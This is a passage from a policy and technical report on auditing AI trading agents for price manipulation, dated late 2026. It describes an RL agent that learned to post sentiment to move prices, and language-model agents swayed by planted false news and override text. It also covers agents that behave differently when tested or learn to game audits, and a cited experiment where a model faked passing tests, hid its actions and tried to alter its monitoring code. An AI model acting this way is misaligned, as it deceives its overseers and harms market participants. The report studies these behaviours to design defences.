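Four other cases suggest how courts might treat such evidence. The outcome of *CFTC v. Wilson* depended partly on what a contract was worth. DRW, the Chicago firm founded by Donald Wilson, held interest-rate swap futures that it considered more valuable than the ordinary swaps they were compared with. Few people traded the contract, so the exchange used bids near the close to set its settlement price. During 2011 DRW repeatedly placed bids above the price of ordinary swaps. Nobody accepted them, but they raised the settlement price and the value of DRW's position.

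The CFTC sued for manipulation, but a federal judge in New York ruled for Wilson and DRW in 2018. He accepted that the contract differed from ordinary swaps in ways that made it more valuable, and that DRW was willing to trade at the prices it bid. The CFTC had not shown that the resulting prices were artificial.

An input log would have helped DRW by showing that it had valued the contract before it bid. But an agent can be willing to trade at every price it offers and still apply price pressure. The agent that buys 35,000 shares at an average of $100.35 believes they are worth $100.40, yet it buys 15,000 of them to benefit its linked position. It might have a good defense under *Wilson* and still fail an audit of the no-pressure claim.

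Ledgerwood and Carpenter describe the case of Anthony DiPlacido, a floor broker found to have manipulated electricity futures. A court upheld the finding, noting that he intentionally paid more than he had to in order to raise the closing price. A log of the offers available at the time would help an auditor detect such overpayment.

*United States v. Phillips* involved an option whose payoff jumped at a threshold exchange rate. Neil Phillips, co-founder of the London hedge fund Glen Point Capital, had bought the option, which paid $20 million if the dollar fell below 12.50 South African rand by early January 2018. Shortly after midnight on December 26, 2017, when few people were trading, he had a bank employee in Singapore sell about $725 million for rand until the rate dipped below 12.50. He told the employee in messages that this was his aim. A New York jury convicted him of commodities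 fraud in 2023, and a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

The rand had strengthened after Cyril Ramaphosa became leader of South Africa's governing party the week before, so a trader could have had a real reason to buy it, but the messages tied the trades to the option. An AI agent might leave no such messages. An auditor could instead replay its trades with the option's threshold moved to 12.40. If the agent then kept selling dollars until the rate reached 12.40, the threshold was driving its orders.

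ARY News' *Reliance gets relief in fraud case* (2026) describes a hedging case that India's Supreme Court ruled on in May 2026. Reliance Industries sold about 5% of its subsidiary Reliance Petroleum in November 2007. Before the sale, 12 other entities shorted futures on the subsidiary under arrangements that passed their profits and losses to Reliance. An auditor who searched only for accounts in Reliance's name would have missed these positions.

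SEBI decided in 2020 that the company had committed fraud by evading position limits, cornering the market and influencing settlement prices. The court overturned that decision, holding that breaking position limits doesn't by itself establish fraud and that a hedge doesn't have to match the holding one for one. SEBI had not met the higher burden of proof that manipulation requires.

The ruling probably helps Jane Street, because SEBI can't treat the mismatch between its share purchases and its options as proof of manipulation. But the mismatch still needs an explanation, because the purchases offset less than a seventh of the exposure the firm added through options that morning, and a firm that only wanted a hedge could have sold fewer options.

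## Inputs that can themselves be manipulated

An agent with a complete log and no linked positions can still move a price for reasons unrelated to value if its inputs reflect its own trading or someone else's lies. The auditor can sort the inputs by who can change them.

| Who can change the input | Examples | What the auditor has to check |
|---|---|---|
| In practice, neither the agent nor an outsider | Official inflation figures, weather readings | That the agent had the figure at the time |
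| The agent, by trading | Recent returns, trading volume, order-book imbalance | How much of the figure the agent caused |
| Other people, by lying | News, social media posts, documents | Whether the content was true and who produced it |

Some inputs belong in more than one row. A headline about heavy buying may be accurate but describe only the agent's own purchases, and a spoofer can falsify the order book.

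### An agent that reacts to its own purchases

Suppose the agent in the running example has no linked position, and buys 50,000 shares for each dollar of outside news and another 50,000 for each dollar the price has just risen. It then receives the 40-cent signal.

| Order | Logged reason | Shares bought | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | News worth 40 cents | 20,000 | $100.20 |
| Second | Price rise of 20 cents | 10,000 | $100.30 |
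| Third | Price rise of 10 cents | 5,000 | $100.35 |
| All later orders | Smaller price rises | 5,000 | $100.40 |

The agent buys 40,000 shares in all and raises the price by 40 cents. Every order has a genuine, logged signal behind it, and a position swap would reveal nothing. But only the first 20 cents of the increase comes from outside information, and the rest comes from the agent's response to its own buying.

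Each order is half the size of the one before because 50,000 shares per dollar, multiplied by an impact of 1 cent per 1,000 shares, is 0.5. If the agent bought 80,000 shares per dollar of price rise, the ratio would be 0.8 and the total would reach 100,000 shares. At 100,000 shares per dollar, each order would be as large as the one before, and the buying would never stop.

The price happens to finish at $100.40, which is what the share is worth. But the agent would have bought the same extra 20,000 shares if its first order had been a mistake, or if a pension fund had bought 20,000 shares for reasons unrelated to value.

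An auditor can't detect the problem from profits either. The follow-on purchases raise the agent's profit from $4,000 to about $5,300 when the news is true, but raise its loss from $4,000 to about $10,700 when the news is worthless.

Order-book imbalance can create a similar loop. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) defines it as the number of shares waiting at the best bid minus the number at the best offer, divided by their sum. It runs from −1 to 1 and accounts for most of the order book's power to predict short-term prices. If 5,000 shares are waiting on each side, the imbalance is zero. An agent can raise it to 0.33 by bidding for another 5,000 shares or by buying 2,500 of the shares on offer. The agent may then read the imbalance it created as a sign that the price is about to rise.

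### Subtracting the agent's footprint

Banning these inputs would be excessive, because other people's trades may carry information that the agent can legitimately use. The auditor should instead remove the part that the agent caused, which is its footprint. The calculation starts from an identity that Hey, Bouchaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact*, use for trading costs: the observed price equals the price without the trader plus the trader's own impact. The auditor would then:

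1. List the agent's trades and open orders from the log.
2. Estimate how far each one moved the price, and how much of that effect remained at each later moment.
3. Subtract these amounts from the logged prices, take the agent's orders out of the order book, and recalculate every input that depends on either.
4. Replay the agent on the corrected inputs.

In the example, the corrected price stays at $100.00, so the replayed agent buys 20,000 shares on the news and then stops. The other 20,000 shares it bought in the original run were a response to its own effect on the price.

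Subtracting the agent's own orders from the order book is simple arithmetic, but other traders may have reacted to those orders. Some may have bought only because the price was rising, like the trend-followers that informed agents draw into simulated bubbles. An estimate of the price without the agent should exclude those purchases too, but nobody can observe that price to check the estimate.

*Exact conditional simulation of Point processes* (Leclère, Ouazzani Chahdi et al., 2026) reconstructs the market as it might have been without a given trader. It models the order book as a stream of random events whose rates depend on how many shares are waiting. Suppose the agent's buying reduced the number of shares on offer, and this raised the arrival rate of new offers from 8 a second to 10. Each recorded offer then has an 80% chance of having arrived anyway. The method uses these probabilities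 to keep or drop each event, adds events that the agent's trading may have prevented, and repeats the process many times.

The result is a range of possible prices, so the auditor should replay the agent on many of the reconstructed paths and report the range of orders it places. The result also depends on the model. Noble and colleagues point out that in an earlier, widely used model of this type, the order book carries on after a large order is complete as if nothing had happened. That model therefore omits the partial fall in price that tends to follow a large purchase, and an auditor who relied on it would subtract too much from the later prices.

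### How wrong the footprint can be

Any error in the impact estimate carries over into footprint subtraction. The usual way to estimate impact is to regress price changes on orders, but informed traders buy when they expect the price to rise, so the regression counts rises that would have happened anyway as impact. *Market Impact Estimation via Causal Foundation Models* (Thumm and Chen, 2026) measured the error in a simulated market where hidden information drove both orders and prices. When the information had its strongest direct effect on prices, the regression overstated impact by about 68%. When it had no direct effect, the regression understated impact by about 43%, because it measured the effect of brief fluctuations in buying, which moved the price less than sustained buying did.

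The table applies errors of those sizes to the running example, assuming that the agent also sells 50,000 shares for each dollar the price falls.

| Estimated impact per 1,000 shares | Price change left after subtraction | Follow-on orders in the replay | Total in the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 cents (43% too low) | Rise of 17.2 cents | Buys 8,600 | 28,600 |
| 1 cent (correct) | None | None | 20,000 |
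| 1.68 cents (68% too high) | Fall of 27.2 cents | Sells 13,600 | 6,400 |

With the high estimate, the auditor would conclude that outside information explains only 6,400 of the 40,000 shares. The regression is most likely to overstate impact when the agent is informed, so the agents that should pass the audit are the most likely to be affected by this error.

Thumm and Chen note that when the information is hidden, records of prices and orders can't by themselves identify the true impact. Randomly withholding some of the agent's orders makes it possible to estimate the average impact, but the impact of any one order may be very different. In a more detailed simulated exchange, Thumm and Chen ran each session with and without a large order. The order moved the price by an average of 0.28 times its usual volatility, but the difference in a single session had a standard deviation of 3.6 times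 that volatility, because one extra order changes much of what follows.

The speed at which impact fades is also hard to estimate. Hey and colleagues fitted a model to about 190,000 large futures orders that the investment firm Capital Fund Management placed between 2012 and 2022. Their best estimate of the timescale was 0.2 days, but making it ten times longer or shorter worsened the model's fit by less than 2%. Suppose the 20-cent impact in the running example faded exponentially. After a day, about 0.1 cents would remain with a timescale of 0.2 days, and 12 cents with a timescale of two days. An agent that follows daily returns could therefore pass or fail depending on which timescale the auditor chose, even though both fit the data almost equally well.

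A firm can reduce the problem by subtracting the agent's estimated price impact from returns before giving them to the agent, and by logging both the raw and adjusted returns. Even a poor estimate helps. If the firm subtracts only half of the true impact, the agent in the example buys about 26,700 shares instead of 40,000.

### A trading agent that also posts

An agent can also influence prices by changing what other traders read. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, a 2025 paper by David Byrd, tests this with two agents in a simulated market that replays real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one index fund.

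The trading agent is trained with reinforcement learning, and its reward is the percentage change in the value of its portfolio. Its inputs are its holdings, its open orders and recent snapshots of the order book. It outputs an order and a number from −1 to 1, and its training includes no explanation of what either means. The number sets the tone of a social media post, which a language model then writes.

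The sentiment agent reads a sample of posts about once a minute, classifies each as positive, neutral or negative, and trades in the direction of the prevailing sentiment. It follows a fixed rule, so it can't learn to rely less on the feed.

Byrd ran 180 trials in which the trading agent could only trade and 180 in which it could also post. Posting raised its average daily profit by 50%, from about $533 to $803, and profit rose on seven of the nine securities. The sentiment agent's average loss grew by 14%. Byrd concludes that the trading agent learned to use the tone of its posts to move prices in its favor.

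The evidence for that is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The sentiment agent's average loss rose only from about $17 to $20 a day, so its extra losses account for very little of the trading agent's $270 gain. Results also varied widely between trials. The gain is about 1.4 standard errors by a rough calculation from the reported spreads, though comparing the same days in pairs might give a clearer answer. Byrd tested the agents only on the hours they had trained on. The experiment shows how an agent could learn to manipulate through posts, but it doesn't establish how much that would earn.

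An audit of this agent's inputs would find little wrong. The order book and the holdings are genuine, the log can be complete, and attribution would trace the orders to those inputs. The posts are outputs, so they don't appear in an input log unless the agent reads its own feed. Subtracting the effect of the agent's trades on the price would also not remove any price rise that its posts caused by persuading others to buy.

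The auditor should therefore apply the same tests to everything the agent sends out. In a position swap, for example, the auditor would replay the agent on the same order book with holdings of 1,000, zero and −1,000 shares, and compare the tone of its posts as well as its orders. If the agent praises the share when it is long and criticizes it when it is short, what it tells other traders depends on its position. To measure how the posts affect prices, the firm could withhold some at random, as it would with orders.

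### False news and language-model agents

Other people can also put falsehoods into the agent's inputs. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) measured how often false information changed the decisions of language-model trading agents. Their main agent used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether to buy, sell or hold 15 US stocks. The whole study covered about 10,000 decisions.

In Wang and Saxena's tests, false information changed the agent's decision in 62% of trials on average, ranging from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon. Text that tried to override the agent's instructions succeeded in only 14%. The agent's decision never changed in 150 reruns without any false item, so randomness doesn't explain the result. In separate tests with invented company and economic events, 87% of the changed decisions went in the direction the falsehood implied.

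Larger models helped only partly. On a set of especially effective falsehoods, the rate was 65% for GPT-4o-mini, 44% for GPT-4o and 45% for GPT-5. Newer models may do better, but an auditor should check carefully how a firm tests them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disregarded every false item labeled as adversarial, but the same items changed 46% of its decisions when they appeared as ordinary headlines.

Cross-checking worked better. When three analyst models assessed the information separately, with a fourth combining their views and a fifth making the trade, the rate fell from 75% for a single model to 9%. When the three analysts debated each other instead, it stayed at 74%, because the debate produced an apparent consensus around the false story. All the analysts read the same feed, so even the successful arrangement didn't independently confirm the facts.

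Wang and Saxena didn't model price impact, but their figures suggest how it could build up. A false item typically led an agent with $20,000 to spend to trade about $16,000 worth of shares. At $100 a share, that is 160 shares, which would move the price in the running example by 0.16 cents. If 250 agents read the same item and each bought that many, their 40,000 shares would raise the price by 40 cents. An auditor who checked any one of these agents would find a tiny impact and a logged headline that explained it.

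Real markets have reacted to false posts on a much larger scale. The AFM describes an April 2025 post, from an account with just over 1,100 followers, that falsely reported President Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause. Within minutes, the S&P 500 went from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, before the White House denied the story. The AFM attributes the swing partly to trading models that took in the rumor, though it doesn't estimate how much they contributed.

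### Telling manipulation from commentary

Wang and Saxena argue that a firm's detector can't reliably catch false or manipulative text by reading the text alone. A false report of an arrest can have the same wording as a true one, so a filter strict enough to stop the false report will often stop the true one too. The detector also needs other information, such as the identity of the source or confirmation from an independent feed.

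In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) looked for signs of manipulation inside the model instead. The language models they studied set product prices in simulated markets and did not trade. Each model had its costs and its recent sales history, and demand was fixed, so general remarks about the market added no useful information. Lee and Park scored the firms' profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level.

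One pessimistic remark lowered the score from 0.61 to −1.88 in a two-firm market run by GPT-4o, and from 0.72 to −0.41 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Lee and Park also tested neutral remarks on three models and found much smaller effects. The rival firm saw no altered text, but in two-firm markets its price moved 83% to 99% as much as the targeted firm's because it was responding to that firm's prices. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. For some models, writing the same prices in a different format changed the outcome, so an input log has to preserve the exact text the agent received as well as the values.

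Lee and Park then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity. In all eleven comparisons they could make, a probe perfectly separated manipulated cases from ordinary ones, even in market runs it had not seen. But the ordinary cases either contained no commentary or showed prices in the usual format, so the probes learned to recognize known attack conditions. Lee and Park acknowledge that the probes did not learn to tell malicious commentary from legitimate commentary, which a trading agent would need to do.

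If a firm offers such a detector as evidence, the auditor should ask how often it flags genuine news, including bad news, and how it performs on falsehoods that were not in its training data. Removing all commentary brought GPT-4o's score back up to 0.08 in the pricing markets, but the commentary there was worthless by design. A trading agent that reads no news loses much of the information that could make its price impact informative, so removing all commentary is not a good alternative for it.

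### When an honest agent trades on a falsehood

Suppose the 40-cent signal in the running example comes from a false takeover report, and the share is really worth $100.00. The agent, which has no linked position, buys 20,000 shares and raises the price to $100.20. When the company denies the report, the price falls back and the agent has lost $4,000. The certificate should treat the four claims separately.

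| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Holds | The log contains the false report |
| Dependence | Holds | Without the report, the replayed agent buys nothing |
| Information | Fails | The report said nothing true about the share's value |
| No pressure | Holds | The agent places the same order whatever the linked position |

The audit should then state in words that the price impact was not informative and that the agent was not the manipulator. A single "fail" would wrongly suggest that the agent acted dishonestly, and a "pass" would certify a price rise based on a lie. The news feed may still be informative on average, so the failure should apply only to this episode, not to every trade based on the feed.

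The manipulator may be hard to find because someone who posts a false report does not have to trade. In Wang and Saxena's study, the attacker could only post, and the agents placed genuine orders of their own. The log should therefore record where each item came from. If the firm has already sent the log's hash to a regulator, it can also show that it did not invent the report later to excuse the order.

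An audit can clear the agent even if the firm manipulated the agent's inputs. Suppose the firm had planted the takeover report and held a linked position of 60,000 shares. The 20-cent rise would add $12,000 to that position, more than covering the $4,000 loss on the shares. The agent's log, replay and position swap would look the same as in the honest case. The auditor therefore has to check whether the firm, its owners or any of its other agents had a connection to the source, and should state in the certificate how far that search went.

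The audit should also record when the agent received the denial. Purchases after that point need another explanation, since the agent then had reason to doubt the report.

The AFM suggests that regulators may need to reinterpret the "any other behaviour" wording in Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation to cover attacks on the data that trading models use. It also holds that firms remain fully accountable for what their systems do. A firm whose agent commits most of its money because of one unconfirmed post has been careless, even if it has not manipulated the market. The certificate could therefore state how large a trade a single unconfirmed item was able to trigger. Wang and Saxena propose limiting that amount, so that an agent needs stronger evidence for a larger trade, but they have not tested how well such a limit works.

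## Deciding what a passed audit is worth

Every test in the audit can miss price pressure, and most can also flag honest trading. The value of a pass depends on how often each mistake happens. Nobody appears to have measured these error rates for an audit of a trading agent's inputs, so the rates below are assumptions.

### From error rates to a probability

Suppose 1% of trading episodes are manipulative, and the audit passes 95% of honest episodes and 60% of manipulative ones. Out of 10,000 episodes, the results would be:

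| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| Manipulative | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 9,465 | 535 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,465 episodes that pass, 60 are manipulative, so a pass lowers the probability of manipulation from 1% to about 0.6%. A failure raises it to about 7.5%, or 40 out of 535. More than nine in ten failed episodes are honest, so a failure alone doesn't justify punishment. But an investigator who looked only at failures would find manipulation about 7.5 times as often as one who picked episodes at random.

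The table shows what happens when one rate improves and the other stays the same.

| Honest episodes that pass | Manipulative episodes that pass | Probability of manipulation after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.63% | 7.5% |
| 99% | 60% | 0.61% | 29% |
| 95% | 10% | 0.11% | 15% |

The value of a certificate depends mostly on the share of manipulative episodes that pass the audit. Cutting that share from 60% to 10% makes a pass about six times as strong as evidence of honesty, while passing more honest episodes makes almost no difference. When a failed audit is used to accuse an agent of manipulation, the share of honest episodes that fail matters more.

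The result also depends on the starting assumption that 1% of episodes are manipulative, which is only a guess. If the figure were 10%, an episode that passed would still have a 6.6% chance of being manipulative.

Repeating the audit helps only if its mistakes are independent. Suppose 1% of agents apply price pressure in every episode. If each audit were an independent chance to catch them, ten passes in a row would lower the probability that an agent is one of them from 1% to about 0.01%. But an agent that uses its signal as a proxy for its position will probably pass every time. If the same agents always pass, the probability after ten passes is still 0.6%, the same as after one.

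### Measuring the rates with planted cases

A tester could estimate the audit's error rates in a simulated market by training some agents with a linked position in the reward and others without one, then giving the auditor their logs without revealing which is which. The honest agents, those without a linked position, should include some that hedge, follow trends or ignore their own price impact, because these are the most likely to fail the audit.

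If 60 of 100 manipulative cases pass the audit, the true pass rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Showing that the rate is low takes more cases. For 95% confidence that it is below 1%, the auditor would have to test about 300 manipulative cases and catch every one.

The overall rate also depends on which kinds of manipulation the tester plants. The pass rates in this table are again assumptions.

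| Type of manipulative case | Share that pass |
|---|---|
| The agent sees the linked position | 5% |
| The clock reveals the position | 45% |
| The signal reveals the position | 95% |
| The auditor doesn't know that the position exists | 95% |

With equal numbers of each type, 60% pass. If 70% of the cases are the first type and the rest are evenly divided, only 27% pass. A firm that chose its own test cases could therefore make a weak audit look strong. A simulator can't show which types are common in real markets, so the certificate should state a separate pass rate for each type.

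Agents may also behave better when they are being tested. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, cited evidence that some models act differently in testing than in real life, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. The AFM also warns that language models sometimes comply because they know they are being evaluated. Goldstein's argument that AI agents can't tell a laboratory from a real market may hold for simple reinforcement learning agents, but a language model can notice that a company's name is invented or that its news is too tidy. A test built from a real trading day, with only the linked position made up, would be harder to spot.

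### When a pass brings legal protection

These calculations assume that agents behave the same way whether or not anyone rewards them for passing. That assumption would fail if a pass protected the firm from prosecution.

The AFM's 2026 study includes a scenario, set ten years in the future, in which self-learning systems learn which behavior triggers alerts and which trades are easiest to justify. The systems minimize their legal exposure, and regulatory reports stop being useful for finding problems. The AFM presents this as a thought experiment and doesn't consider its extreme form realistic, but the study also describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic that found similar behavior outside finance. A language model rewarded for completing programming tasks learned to end programs early so that tests appeared to pass. It also hid its actions and tried to alter the code that monitored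 it.

In the running example, suppose the auditor estimates that the information-only order was between 16,000 and 27,000 shares, and passes any order in that range. An agent with a linked position of 60,000 shares can buy 27,000 and pass. The firm then expects to make $3,710 more than it would by trading on information alone, compared with $9,000 if the agent bought 50,000. It keeps about 40% of the gain with less than a quarter of the price pressure.

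The agent can also choose when to apply the pressure. Buying a few thousand shares too many on good news is much easier to explain than buying 10,000 on bad news. If the firm's training reward includes a penalty for failing audits, the agent can learn this timing without anyone intending it. The penalty also favors agents that respond to a proxy for their position, because a position swap would catch an agent that responds to its position directly.

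Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If each version of a manipulative agent has a 60% chance of passing and the firm can train and submit five, the chance that at least one passes is 99%, provided the results are independent. The certificate should therefore list every version the firm submitted, including those that failed.

Suppose gaming raises the share of manipulative episodes that pass from 60% to 90%. A pass then lowers the probability of manipulation only from 1% to 0.95%, and a failure raises it only to 2%. If legal protection also emboldened firms, so that 3% of episodes were manipulative, a certified episode would have a 2.8% chance of being manipulative, higher than the 1% for an average episode before certification began.

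Honest firms would also change their behavior. An agent might stop trading on an unusual but accurate signal because an auditor would find it hard to assess, and that information would then take longer to reach the price.

One reply is that the audit should only help investigators decide where to look. A pass would not protect the firm if other evidence emerged, so the firm would gain less from gaming the audit. It would still benefit from attracting less attention, but investigators could reduce this advantage by examining some passing episodes at random. At the original rates, they would expect to find only about one manipulative episode in every 160 checked, so these checks would do more to deter gaming than to measure it.

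Firms may not pay for an audit if passing it brings them no benefit. The AFM suggests more predictable and proportionate supervision for well-governed AI and closer scrutiny for opaque systems. This would give firms a reason to take part, but also a reason to look better governed than they are. A reasonable compromise is to let a firm cite the audit as evidence that it took care, without letting a pass prevent an investigation or decide a case.

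### Who should run the audit

No single organization is well placed to do the whole job.

| Auditor | Access to positions | Access to the model and log | Independence | Risk to trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | Its own, but perhaps not its owners' | Full, unless it rents the model | Low | Low |
| An outside auditor | Whatever the firm discloses | Whatever the contract allows | Moderate, since the firm pays | Moderate, since the auditor may also work for competitors |
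| The exchange | Those held on its own market | Usually only the orders | Moderate, since the firm pays it trading fees | Moderate, since the exchange has other trading firms as customers |
| The regulator | Broad, though foreign records may take time | Broad, if it has the legal power and the staff | High | Lower in daily use, but secrets may come out in court |

Even the firm may lack access to the model. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that, in a survey of AI at UK financial firms, third parties supplied 39% of the reported systems and 53% of the most important ones. The law firm lists audit rights and notice of model updates among the terms that firms now focus on in AI contracts. Without these terms, a firm may be unable to get the exact version of the model that an auditor needs to replay.

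Dividing the work between the regulator and an outside auditor would solve several of these problems. The regulator would choose the episodes, supply the list of linked positions, and assign the auditor so that the firm couldn't look for a lenient one. The auditor would then run the replays on the firm's computers and take away only the results. The firm would keep its log and model secret, but the hashes it had sent to the regulator beforehand would show whether it had changed either one. The auditor would still see much of the strategy, so the contract should bar its staff from working for a competitor for some time afterwards.

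This would cost more than a self-assessment, so the regulator could reserve it for firms with large linked positions, which gain the most from price pressure, and rely on other firms' own tests.

### When a certificate lapses

A certificate for a past episode doesn't expire, but the auditor should withdraw it if a missing input or an undisclosed linked position turns up later. Using it to predict what the agent will do next is riskier, and three kinds of change should end that use.

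Retraining is the clearest reason to repeat an audit. The AFM notes that later training can erode earlier safeguards, and wants firms to be able to show that the safeguards still work afterwards. An agent that learns continuously would need a new certificate after every update, which is impractical. The firm could instead replay a fixed set of test cases after each update and order a full audit if the results moved too far. It should compare the results with those of the certified version, not the previous version. Twenty updates that each added 500 shares to the average order would add 10,000 shares, even if no single update looked important.

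A new input also invalidates the certificate, because it may reveal the agent's position or give an outsider a new way to mislead the agent. New tools and new stored memories count as new inputs. A change of data supplier may count too, even if the new feed is supposed to contain the same news.

A new linked position can fall outside the certificate even if the agent hasn't changed. If the auditor tested positions of up to 100,000 shares in either direction, the certificate shouldn't cover a swap on 500,000 shares. It also shouldn't cover an option whose payoff jumps at a particular price if the auditor tested only ordinary swaps.

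The certificate should also expire, because the market may become deeper or shallower, which changes the size of the information-only order, and because firms will gradually learn what the auditor looks for. The auditor should replace some of the planted cases at each audit and keep the new ones secret.

### What authorities ask for in late 2026

The Bank of England has moved towards new rules for autonomous agents but has not written them. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* describes Sarah Breeden's June speech as a potential shift, after years in which the Bank said existing frameworks were sufficient. In *Agents of change*, Breeden said that those frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve every action was unlikely to be realistic. She suggested that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability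 might be needed.

An audit of one agent's inputs wouldn't address the risk that many agents respond to the same trigger in the same way. For example, 250 agents could each pass while all responding to the same headline. They could make a crisis worse even if none of them is manipulating prices. Much of what Breeden said about trading concerned the market as a whole. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to simulate this herding. Breeden also raised the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a crash.

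Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November that autonomous trading agents could act collusively, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall had raised similar concerns in 2024, when he stressed the need for rigorous testing and warned that heads of trading would be responsible if something went wrong.

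The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control agents, individually and in groups. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of agents in systemically important financial functions limited, but wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority. In a UK survey, 80% of firms that answered in full had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to make high-impact decisions such as executing trades, even after planned deployments.

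The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told a parliamentary committee in October that it was not yet asking for new powers over AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA plans a framework for agents in finance, covering their identity, delegated authority, accountability and how they carry out transactions. The FCA also said its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. A failed audit might eventually fall under those rules, particularly if the firm found price pressure and stopped the agent before it did much harm.

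That month the FCA also published examples of good and poor practice, with 20 short case studies. It describes the good examples as "illustrative, non-exhaustive" (quoted in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking*, 2026), so following them would not amount to certification.

The AFM's proposals come closest to the audit. Besides suggesting documentation standards, it wants every agent that can place, change or cancel orders to have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that answers for it. Any agent created by another agent would inherit its parent's regulatory status. This would establish who should be named on the certificate, but the auditor would still have to determine whose positions to search. The AFM also wants regulators to monitor how models behave in live trading instead of relying on the constraints built into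 them.

Currency markets have a voluntary code of conduct, the FX Global Code. According to Bloomberg's *AI and 24-Hour Trading Test Rules Governing Currency Markets* (2026), the committee responsible for the code is examining whether some of its principles need updating for new technology, although some market participants think the existing principles are broad enough.

As of early December 2026, none of the AFM, the Bank of England and the FCA appears to require firms to attribute a trading agent's orders to its inputs, and none appears to recognize such an attribution as proof that the agent's price impact is informative. A firm could still offer an attribution as evidence that it can reconstruct its trading decisions, as the EU's RTS 6 rules already require, but it would have to persuade the regulator that the method was sound.
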